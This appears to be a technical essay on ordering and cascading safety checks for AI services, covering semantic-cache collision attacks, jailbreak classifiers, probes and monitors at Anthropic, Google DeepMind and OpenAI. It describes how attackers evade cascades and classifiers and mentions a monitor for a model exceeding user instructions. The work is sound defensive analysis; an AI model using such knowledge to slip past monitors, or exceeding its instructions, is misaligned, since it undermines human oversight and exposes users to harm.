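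The version in the key must also be the one the checks used. Suppose the policy changes at noon, and an answer passes the old output check at 11:59 but is stored just after noon. If the storage step looks up the current version, it will file the answer under the new policy, and the system will keep serving it until it expires. The system should record the version when the check runs and keep it with the answer.

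Apache APISIX's documented cache key includes the model and its settings but not the moderation rules. Operators can add variables to the key, including ones taken from request headers, so they could include a policy version or a customer's identity. The gateway should set these values itself, because a caller who could choose the customer identity could read another customer's cached answers.

Cached answers can also stay in use longer than the configured lifetimes suggest. By default, APISIX keeps exact matches for one hour and semantic matches for 24 hours. In API7's version, a semantic hit can copy an old answer into the exact cache. If the copy gets a full hour, the answer could remain in use for up to 25 hours. Shortening the exact cache's lifetime to a few minutes would only reduce that to just over 24 hours.

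### Why similarity weakens the link between question and answer

A semantic cache converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close it is to the embeddings of stored questions. If the closest score reaches a set threshold, the user gets the answer to that stored question. The input and output checks approved the stored question and its answer, but if the lookup comes first, the pipeline returns that answer without checking the new question.

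The similarity threshold can't fully separate equivalent questions from related ones. In an example from Apache APISIX, "What is Apache APISIX?" and "Can you explain what Apache APISIX is?" have a similarity of 0.9487. They match only because the example sets the threshold at 0.92 instead of the default 0.95. Lowering the threshold finds more paraphrases but also matches similarly worded questions that have different answers. *Why Semantic AI Caching Needs Policy Boundaries* recommends testing pairs that differ in a negation, a name, a date or the user's permissions.

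The comparison may also leave out part of the conversation. By default, APISIX compares only the latest user message and ignores system instructions, the model's earlier replies and tool results. "Is it safe for children?", asked about one medicine, could therefore match the same question about another. Microsoft warns users of its gateway that similarity matching can return incorrect, outdated or unsafe answers.

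Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a key that matches similar questions can't also resist deliberate collisions as strongly as a cryptographic hash does.

### LaCache: checking the start of the answer

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that compares answers as well as questions. An attacker can freely word a question to collide with another user's, but has much less control over the model's answer to it and none over the genuine answer to the other user's question.

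The cache stores a key for the first 20 tokens of each answer along with the answer itself. When a new question matches an old one, LaCache works as follows:

1. A small, fast model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer.
2. The cache compares this opening with the opening of the stored answer.
3. If they are similar enough, the user gets the stored answer.
4. If not, the main model answers the question, reusing as much of the new opening as it accepts.

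Liang and colleagues prove that the check detects a collision with high probability under two assumptions. Let *y* be the genuine answer, *z* the stored one, and *y*ₖ and *z*ₖ their first *k* tokens. Let *d* be the distance in meaning between two texts. One assumption is that the matching method matches texts more than *δ* apart with a probability of less than *p*.

- The answers differ clearly: *d*(*y*, *z*) > *δ*/*C*, for some constant *C* between 0 and 1.
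- Their openings reflect the difference: *d*(*y*ₖ, *z*ₖ) > *ε*ᵐ⁻ᵏ *d*(*y*, *z*), where *m* is the length of the shorter answer and *ε* is a constant between 0 and 1.

Together these give *d*(*y*ₖ, *z*ₖ) > *ε*ᵐ⁻ᵏ *δ*/*C*. If *k* is large enough that *ε*ᵐ⁻ᵏ is at least *C*, the openings are more than *δ* apart. The check then detects the collision with probability at least 1 − *p*, however the attacker worded the question.

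The assumptions held for most of the test data. None of 500 random pairs of texts matched, so *p* appears to be small. In more than 95% of the attacks measured, the openings were further apart than *δ*, although the margin was small with one of the two embedding models. However, the answers were short. In more than half the pairs, at least one answer had no more than 20 tokens, so its "opening" was the whole answer. Where both answers were longer, the openings preserved nearly all of the difference on average. The results overall are still weaker evidence about answers several pages long.

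In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues tested four kinds of attack and counted only cases where the attacker had already put a harmful answer in the cache. Without protection, the cache served that answer in 80% to 97% of cases, depending on the kind of attack. With LaCache, the rates were 0%, 1%, 4% and 14%. Using a language model to screen the questions instead worked almost as well against one kind of attack, but let through 44% to 87% of attacks of the other three kinds. Attackers who adapted to LaCache succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts with one method and none of 200 with another.

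Answers that begin correctly and turn harmful later are a greater problem, because the check covers only the opening. About 17% of such attempts succeeded. The guarantee also excludes subtle misinformation that stays close to the genuine answer. An output check on the whole stored answer could catch some of the late changes, but plausible misinformation would be hard for either check to detect.

LaCache also doesn't check whether the user may see an answer or whether the answer complies with the current rules. If the model would still begin its answer the same way after the policy change at noon, the old answer passes. The cache key therefore still needs to include the policy version and the user or customer, unless other checks cover them on every hit.

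The protection reduces the cache's benefit. Across four combinations of language and embedding models, LaCache kept roughly 89% to 93% of the hits on harmless paraphrases. The extra check took about 69 milliseconds per query with the small model and 109 without it. Liang and colleagues estimate that the protected cache would still save 73% to 97% as much computing power as an unprotected one, depending on the hit rate and the length of the answers.

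## What the order costs

A veto series can save money even without a cache, because a request that one check rejects skips the remaining checks. The saving depends on which checks come first.

### The cost-to-rejection rule

Suppose check A costs *a* and passes a share *p* of requests, and check B costs *b* and passes a share *q*. If A runs first, every request incurs the cost of A, but only those that pass it incur the cost of B. The average cost per request is therefore *a* + *pb*. With B first, it is *b* + *qa*. A should go first if

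*a* + *pb* < *b* + *qa*, which rearranges to *a*/(1 − *p*) < *b*/(1 − *q*).

The check with the lower ratio of cost to probability of rejecting a request goes first. This ratio is the average cost per rejection, so a check that costs 2 units per request and rejects 2% of requests costs 100 units for each request it rejects.

A longer series costs *c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*c*₃ and so on. Swapping two neighbouring checks changes only their two terms, so the same comparison applies to every neighbouring pair. The cheapest order therefore runs from the lowest ratio to the highest, provided the checks are independent, meaning passing one doesn't affect the chance of passing another.

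The rule comes from factory inspection and job scheduling. Price described the inspection problem in 1959, according to Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972). A manufactured item goes through a series of tests until it fails one, and the factory wants the cheapest sequence. Price solved this by calculating the cost of every sequence. Mitten proved that sorting by the ratio gives the cheapest sequence directly. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar classify the inspection problem as a special case of a known scheduling problem.

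*Predicate Migration* (Hellerstein and Stonebraker, 1993) applied an equivalent formula to database queries and credited it to W. E. Smith's 1956 work on scheduling. One example query searched for satellite maps from a certain week and frequency channel that showed more than 1% snow cover. Measuring snow cover required a slow analysis of each image. The query took more than 20 minutes in the original order and about 3 seconds when the week and channel were checked first.

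### A worked example with three checks

Savings that large are possible only if the cheap conditions discard nearly everything. Most requests to an AI service are harmless and pass every check, as in this example:

| Check | Cost | Share rejected | Cost per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 2 | 2% | 100 |
| Integrity | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Content | 100 | 1% | 10,000 |

The cheapest order is policy, integrity, content, which costs 2 + 0.98 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.999 × 100 = 100.882 units per request. Putting integrity first is safer and costs 1 + 0.999 × 2 + 0.999 × 0.98 × 100 = 100.900 units, which is 0.018 units (less than 0.02%) more. Over a million requests, the difference equals the cost of 180 content checks. The most expensive order (content, integrity, policy) costs only about 2% more than the cheapest.

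The differences are small because the order affects only the cost of requests that some check rejects. About 97% of requests pass all three checks and cost 103 units each in any order. For the same reason, reordering the checks can't make a veto series faster for users whose requests go through.

Moving the integrity check ahead of the policy check adds the cost of the integrity check times the policy check's rejection rate, minus the cost of the policy check times the integrity check's rejection rate. Here that is 1 × 0.02 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.018. The added cost is therefore high when the integrity check has a high cost and the policy check rejects many requests. An integrity check might cost 50 units if it has to hash a very large model file, and a policy check might reject half the requests to a public address that strangers often probe.

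| Change to the example | Cheapest order | Integrity, policy, content | Content, policy, integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.882 | 100.900 (+0.02%) | 102.950 (+2%) |
| Policy rejects 50% | 52.450 | 52.948 (+0.9%) | 102.475 (+95%) |
| Integrity costs 50 | 148.510 | 149.900 (+0.9%) | 150.490 (+1.3%) |
| Both | 76.750 | 101.948 (+33%) | 126.730 (+65%) |

In the last two rows, the lowest-cost order runs the integrity check last, after the content check has opened the file. The cost rule doesn't account for side effects, so the operator has to add the safety requirement separately. For such cases, Hellerstein and Stonebraker use a result by Monma and Sidney: if one check must precede another but has the worse ratio, the lowest-cost permissible order runs it immediately before the other. In the last row, that order is policy, integrity, content, which costs 76.950 units, 0.3% more than the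 lowest-cost order without the requirement.

The operator therefore needs to know which checks depend on the integrity check. A policy check can safely run before it if it looks only at the user's credentials, but not if it reads its rules from the file. In Claude Code, for example, a project's own settings could suppress the trust question. When the policy check reads its rules from the file, the operator has to accept the 33%.

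### Correlated checks and parallel checks

Multiplying pass probabilities is correct only if the checks are independent. Correlation doesn't affect the cost of a two-check pipeline, because the cost of the second check depends only on how many requests the first lets through. From the third check on, the cost also depends on whether the earlier checks catch the same requests. Two classifiers trained on similar data may overlap so much that the second rejects few of the requests the first let through.

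*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) gives an extreme example with *n* equally expensive checks. All but one are identical and reject 51% of items, and the remaining check rejects the other 49%. The ratio rule runs all the identical checks first, which averages 0.49*n* + 0.51 checks per item, or 5.41 when there are ten checks. Running one identical check and then the different one averages 1.49.

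The solution is to use conditional rates. After choosing the first check, the system picks each later one by comparing how much the remaining checks reject of what the earlier ones let through, again relative to cost. Finding the lowest-cost order of correlated checks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Babu and colleagues proved that the order their method chooses never costs more than four times the minimum, and in their experiments it was usually the lowest-cost order. A pipeline with three checks has only six possible orders, so its operator can compare them all.

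Measuring conditional rates takes extra work because rejected items normally skip the later checks. Babu and colleagues' system runs the remaining checks on a random sample of rejected items and reorders the checks as traffic changes. An AI pipeline could do the same if it kept the sampled items away from the main model and processed them in isolation. Automatic reordering would also have to follow fixed ordering requirements, such as running integrity checks before content checks.

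If all three checks start at once and run to completion, every request costs 103 units. If the units also measure time, a harmless request waits 100 units instead of 103. A compromise is to run the policy and integrity checks together and start the content check once both have passed. The average cost is then 100.902 units, a harmless request waits 102, and strangers can't trigger the expensive check.

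### Early amplification

Average costs can be misleading because outsiders can change the traffic. If a system does resource-intensive work before authorization, a weakness called early amplification (CWE-408), outsiders can drive up its costs. MITRE's example is a function that reads a whole file into memory before checking whether the user owns it. Someone with no right to the file can request it repeatedly until the server runs out of memory or processing time.

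Suppose the service in the three-check example receives 10,000 ordinary requests a day, and a stranger sends another 10,000 that look harmless but fail the policy check. If the policy check runs first, the stranger's requests add 20,000 units, about 2% of the usual daily total. If the content check runs first, they add about a million units and double the total. An integrity check that hashes large files for anyone who asks can cause the same problem.

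Eleven recorded vulnerabilities fall into this MITRE category, nine of them from 2026, although changes in labelling may explain part of the increase. One is in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Until version 2026.3.31, it parsed Microsoft Teams messages before authenticating the sender, so strangers could exhaust its resources. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

The fix is to authenticate a message before parsing it. Some services sign the message body, so the receiver has to read the body to verify the signature, but it can still limit the length and verify the raw bytes before parsing.

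### A pipeline that reserves the GPU for uncertain cases

Because content checks usually cost the most to run, some designs divide them into stages. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-stage pipeline for detecting jailbreaks. A filter first looks for suspicious text patterns. LightGBM, a classifier that relies largely on word frequencies, then runs on a CPU. If LightGBM is confident, it blocks or allows the prompt. Otherwise, the prompt goes to Mamba, a small language model that runs on a GPU. Because LightGBM can allow a prompt that Mamba never checks, the pipeline is not a veto series, and the order of the stages can affect the verdict.

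Majhi and colleagues drew the prompts from nine public collections. They tested the classifiers on familiar kinds of prompts, on the same prompts with disguised spelling, and on prompts from five collections they kept out of LightGBM's training data. The table gives average delays and F1 scores. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and a perfect score is 1.

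| Prompts | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | All three stages | Share reaching the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.968, 49 ms | 0.960, 24 ms | 0.911, 33 ms | 1.9% |
| Disguised | 0.948, 66 ms | 0.927, 24 ms | 0.942, 39 ms | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.412, 49 ms | 0.981, 24 ms | 0.573, 43 ms | 20.3% |

LightGBM is cheaper than Mamba but slower. Majhi and colleagues estimate that LightGBM costs $2.77 per million requests and Mamba $6.80, though they used rental prices for less powerful machines than the ones they timed the models on. An operator who wants short delays might therefore order the checks differently from one who wants low bills. A simpler CPU classifier was cheap and fast, at 3.4 milliseconds, and scored 0.964 on familiar prompts.

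Putting the pattern filter in front of LightGBM reduced accuracy on familiar prompts from 0.968 to 0.909. If the filter only blocks prompts, these scores imply that the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from about 3% to at least 18%. Later stages can't correct these mistakes because blocked prompts never reach them.

The main problem on unfamiliar attacks was that LightGBM labelled 72% of them harmless with enough confidence to skip the GPU stage. Mamba's score of 0.981 does not show that it solves this problem, because 97% of the prompts in this test were attacks and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. Mamba's published precision implies that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. The comparison may also favour Mamba, because the same trained version of Mamba was used in all three tests, whereas LightGBM was retrained without the five collections.

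### When more traffic reaches the expensive stage

The share of prompts reaching the GPU rose from 1.9% to 20.3% when the attacks were unfamiliar. An operator who bought only enough GPU capacity for 1.9% of prompts would run short when new attacks appeared. On a separate test for toxic language, the same confidence settings sent 99.5% of samples to the GPU.

A cheap first stage can increase the total cost if it settles too few requests. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026), adding a first stage saves money only if the share of requests it settles exceeds its cost divided by the cost of the second stage. At Majhi and colleagues' prices, LightGBM must therefore settle more than 41% of prompts when it runs before Mamba. If it settles only 0.5%, as in the toxicity test, the two stages cost about $9.54 per million requests,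 compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone.

With three or more stages, comparing only neighbouring stages can give the wrong answer about whether a stage saves money. In one of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, the stages cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The first settles only 10% of requests, so it appears to waste money, but removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units because the second stage can't settle those requests and passes them to the third. Operators should therefore compare the cost of the whole pipeline with and without a stage.

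The cost of an expensive check depends on the length of the requests sent to it as well as their number. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that sending 2% of traffic to a model 25 times as expensive should cut costs almost 17-fold compared with sending everything there. If the requests in that 2% are 100 times as long as the others, costs fall by only about a third. A rate limit on an expensive check should therefore count the amount of text or computing time rather than the number of requests.

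Rate limits also depend on the order of checks. Before authentication, a service can apply only a rough limit, for instance by network address. After authentication, it can limit each customer separately, so that one customer's requests don't use up everyone's capacity.

Skipping content checks when their budget runs out is the worst response, because an attacker could use up the budget with harmless requests and then send the harmful one. Falling back on a check that uses less compute has a similar weakness. On the unfamiliar prompts, for example, the GPU stage caught 397 attacks that the first two stages missed. It is safer to queue or refuse requests that need the content check and continue with those that don't. Attackers can still cause delays, but they can't get a request through without the checks it needs.

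*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that limits retries in this way. One language model proposes changes to another model's instructions, and the system allows up to three attempts for each kind of rejection. If they all fail, it abandons the change and restores the last version that worked.

### Whether the cheap order is also the trustworthy one

Wahi's system puts each change through three gates:

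1. Mechanical checks, which cost almost nothing, limit the number of edits and confirm that the new instructions are in a valid format.
2. A second language model, called the Teacher, grades the change using around 10,000 tokens.
3. The system applies the change, reruns its tests using tens of millions of tokens, and reverses the change if the results get worse.

Wahi argues that this order is both the cheapest and the most trustworthy, and that the two "coincide exactly".

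The argument is sound for the mechanical checks. Instructions in an invalid format are useless regardless of the Teacher's verdict, and persuasive wording can't change the result of a format check. These checks also can't approve anything by themselves, so a weak one lets nothing extra through as long as the later gates still run.

Wahi uses "trustworthy" in two senses. The mechanical checks are trustworthy because nobody can argue with their results, and the final tests are trustworthy because they measure what the change does. The Teacher, which comes between them, has neither advantage, so trustworthiness doesn't rise steadily from gate to gate. Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over about fifty rounds. Six of them involved changes that passed the first two gates and then made the results worse, including one that cut a test score from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi's system could reverse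 these changes, but a pipeline that monitors an agent can't let it send an email as a trial and then take the email back.

Mechanical checks can also be wrong. In Wahi's system, the mechanical check rejected two changes because it allowed only one added example, while the model proposing changes could add up to three. Majhi and colleagues' pattern filter is a more serious counterexample. It was the cheapest stage, followed fixed rules and came first, but it appears to have blocked at least 15% more of the harmless prompts in the familiar test. The processing time it saved was worth about a dollar per million requests at their prices.

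The two orders also differ when the trustworthy check is expensive, as with the 50-unit integrity check. The cost rule would run the integrity check after the content check, which may be too late if opening the file does the damage.

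## Screening all traffic and escalating what is flagged

The staged jailbreak detector in the previous section saved money by settling most prompts before they reached the GPU. An escalation cascade is a simpler version, in which a cheap check either passes a request or refers it to a more expensive check. AI companies use cascades to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one providing the service could double the cost of the service.

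### A pass at the first stage is final

A cascade violates premise 4, that every check runs unless an earlier one has rejected the request. If the first stage passes a harmful request, the second never receives it, so it can't correct the mistake, however accurate it is.

Recall is the share of harmful items that a check catches, or one minus its false negative rate. Let *r*₁ be the first stage's recall, and *r*₂ the second stage's recall on the harmful items that the first flagged. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the false positive rates, defined in the same way. The stages cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per request, and the first flags a share *e* of all traffic. For the whole cascade:

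- Recall is *r*₁*r*₂.
- The false positive rate is *f*₁*f*₂.
- The average cost per request is *c*₁ + *ec*₂.

The second stage's rates are conditional on the first stage having flagged the input, and they can differ greatly from its standalone rates. Since *r*₂ is at most 1, the cascade's recall cannot exceed *r*₁.

In a veto series, by contrast, the second check examines the requests that the first one passed, so it can catch harmful requests that the first one missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and each of two checks flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors.

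| | Cascade | Veto series |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | 81 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked, of 9,900 | 99 | 1,881 |
| Requests that reach the second check | 1,080 | 8,920 |

The cascade misses 19 harmful requests instead of one, but it blocks far fewer harmless ones. Its designer can recover some of the lost recall by making the first stage more sensitive, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. If the first stage flagged 99% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, and the second stage were unchanged, the cascade would block 89 harmful requests and 297 harmless ones.

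Swapping the two stages would affect only the cost, not these verdicts. With fixed thresholds, this kind of cascade blocks a request only if both checks flag it, whichever runs first. Order does affect the verdict if the first stage can also block requests by itself, or if its score counts towards the final decision.

### One classifier for both question and answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic developed to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a set of written rules about what to block.

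The original system used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and a smaller one read the model's answer as the model wrote it. Because each classifier saw only part of the exchange, attackers could evade the first by scattering a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, and the second by getting the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question.

These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. In a test of two, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The size of the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

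Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first, then judges the prompt and answer together as the model writes. To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single method for getting detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

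Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two in the new system worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because a larger model now had to process the answers.

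### Where the cascade's money goes

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much per exchange and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units on average. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so making the second stage cheaper could save at most 23%.

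This version cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of the saving. The second stage also used a newer model, which by itself reduced the cost threefold. Adding the first stage reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. The cost formula predicts a factor of 2.3, and the rounded inputs may explain some of the difference.

Because the first stage accounted for most of the cost, the next step was to replace it with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, the internal values the model already computes as it processes and generates text. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

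The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Ordinary training would therefore teach it to flag harmless openings that precede something harmful. To avoid this, Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the positions where its harm scores were highest. On a fixed set of past attacks, the probe did almost as well as the second-stage classifier.

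In the final system, the probe monitors all exchanges and escalates about 5.5% of them. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system averages about 0.055 units per exchange, 7.9 times less than the two-classifier cascade's 0.433. This agrees with the reported savings of roughly eightfold over that cascade and 40-fold over the single exchange classifier.

Once the probe escalates an exchange, the system bases its decision on the scores from both stages, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than another text classifier's scores did, so the probe and the classifier could correct some of each other's mistakes. They can do this only for exchanges that the probe has escalated.

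| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per million queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

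The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its original classifiers in 2025, but slightly above the rates for the two systems just before this one. Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

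The cost savings are much better established than the security gains. If the old system and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable and every query were an independent attempt, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final system against the two-classifier cascade gives about half the time. Real queries aren't independent, because one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

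The test conditions also changed. The systems protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the first comparison much. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. No tester in the programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either cascade, but outside experts found such methods against the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

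### Two thresholds at Google DeepMind

In Google DeepMind's cascade, the first stage can block a request as well as pass it. Kramár and colleagues built it to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A probe gives each prompt a score *s*, and two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, determine what happens next:

- If *s* ≤ *τ*₁, the system allows the prompt.
- If *τ*₁ < *s* < *τ*₂, a language model decides.
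- If *s* ≥ *τ*₂, the system blocks the prompt.

Accepting the probe's confident verdicts saves the cost of a second check on obvious attacks, but it also means that no later check corrects the probe when it confidently misses an attack or flags harmless traffic. Majhi and colleagues' CPU classifier had the same weakness with unfamiliar attacks.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and it called Flash for about 8% of prompts. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash alone. If every prompt cost the same to check, calling Flash for 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as calling it for all of them. The difference could arise because the escalated prompts were much shorter than average, which is possible because one test set had prompts averaging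 more than 900,000 tokens. The two figures may also describe different threshold settings.

The results depend on how much weight each type of error gets. Kramár and colleagues counted blocking an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as missing an attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many users. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. But the probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Most of the cascade settings had overlapping error bars, so their exact ranking is uncertain.

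The probe's design matters more in a cascade than it would in a veto series, because later checks never see an attack the probe misses. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, where the harmless text diluted the signal. The selected probe, which looks for the most suspicious short passage, missed 3%. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

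### Choosing which cases to escalate

Kramár and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error. The language model costs more to run than the probe, but it can be wrong about prompts the probe classifies correctly. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes escalating the cases where a second opinion is likely to help, which are not always the ones where the probe is uncertain.

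They define the value of escalating an item as the probability the larger model assigns to the correct answer minus the probability the probe assigns to it. In one of their examples, the probe correctly gave a routine medical scan report a high-risk score of only 0.05, whereas the larger model gave it almost 1. The value of escalating the report was −0.95, yet a rule based on the probe's uncertainty sent it to the larger model.

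The system can't calculate this value for new items, because doing so requires the correct answer. Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict the value, and escalate an item when the prediction exceeds a threshold. This can help with the first probe's confident mistakes, since the second may escalate items that the first would have passed. However, both probes read the same activations, so they may fail on some of the same items. The predictions were also only moderately accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.33 with the true values when the larger model was strong.

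The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. The operator limits either the share of items escalated or the error rate, and chooses how often the method may exceed that limit. The method tests candidate thresholds on labelled examples and keeps only those with strong enough evidence that they stay within the limit. It then picks the one that does best on the other measure.

With a limit of 35% on escalations and a strong larger model, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the most uncertain items. With a weak larger model, the gain was 6.6 points. With the weak model, the method stopped escalating at about 35% even when the limit was 80%, because further calls didn't help.

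In another test, the cascade had to be at least 80% accurate, and the method was allowed to miss that target in up to 10% of trials. It missed the target in 5.6% of 500 trials, while choosing a threshold that looked accurate enough on the same examples missed it in 43.6%. However, the method found no threshold it could guarantee in a third of the trials, and when it did find one, it escalated 45% of items on average, compared with 21% for the simpler approach.

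The guarantee assumes that future items come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Attackers break this assumption when they change their methods, and a new product or a change in the customer base can break it too. Half the items in the test sets were high-stakes, whereas harmful requests are rare in most services. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a system that never blocks anything is 98% accurate, so a guarantee of 80% accuracy would be worthless. An operator would need a separate guarantee for recall, with enough harmful examples to test it.

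### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect conversations about sensitive topics such as biology. A reasoning model then examines those conversations and blocks answers that violate the rules. The classifier only has to identify the topic, without working out whether the user is a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports recall on biology of 96% for the topic classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning monitor. Multiplying these gives a combined recall of 80.4%, but this is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the first figure on examples resembling ordinary traffic and the second on difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

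OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports recall for the whole cascade, so there is no need to multiply rates measured on different data. Recall on a deliberately difficult test set was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. These figures don't show how much harmful content gets through in ordinary use, and they aren't comparable with the figure obtained by multiplying the 2025 rates.

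For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added topic classifiers that use the model's activations. A conversation goes to the reasoning monitor if any topic classifier flags it, so one can catch what another misses. For some higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer when they detect signs of harm, and the rest appears only after a separate check clears it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same design.

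### When layers miss the same attacks

Operators often add layers hoping that an attack will have to get past all of them. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the layers' errors are independent, but 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks.

OpenAI's July figures suggest how large this effect can be. They include separate recall rates for prompts and for the model's answers. Overall recall is higher than either, so it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the monitoring system flagged the prompt or the answer. If all three rates cover the same conversations, they imply the following miss rates:

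| Area | Prompt missed | Answer missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both areas, about four times as many conversations got past both checks as would be expected if the checks' errors were independent. In cybersecurity, the answer check missed about 77% of the conversations that the prompt check had missed, compared with 20% of all conversations. Checking prompts as well as answers raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points. The overlap in what the two checks miss is understandable, since the same system applies the same rules at both points.

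A two-stage cascade catches more harmful requests when both stages miss the same ones, because a request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage misses 10% of harmful requests, combined recall is 90% when they miss the same requests but only 80% when they miss entirely different ones. Making the second stage different from the first therefore doesn't improve a simple cascade. Differences help when one check can catch what another misses, as with OpenAI's several topic classifiers.

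An attacker can evade a cascade without defeating its strongest check. If the first stage classifies a request as harmless or off-topic, the request never reaches the second. Improving the reasoning model behind a topic classifier therefore doesn't help catch harmful conversations that the classifier fails to flag.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards several times and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on the classifiers' labels. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

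### Ways to reduce shared failures

The most direct fix for a check that sees only part of the context is to give it the whole context. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this by reading a question and its answer together, which takes more compute, as described above. A check on an agent may also need to see earlier tool calls, because several steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

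Building checks differently can reduce the overlap in their mistakes. OpenAI trains the main model's refusals separately from its biology classifiers for this reason. Anthropic's probe uses activations, while its text classifier uses text. Checks with different designs can still learn the same errors from their training data. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on labels from another classifier, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes. An operator therefore needs to measure the overlap by running the checks on the same set of attacks.

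A monitor that doesn't depend on the cascade's first stage can catch some of the harmful activity that the cascade misses. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor for tasks in which the model uses tools. It observes the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and it targets misbehaviour by the model more than misuse by the user. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

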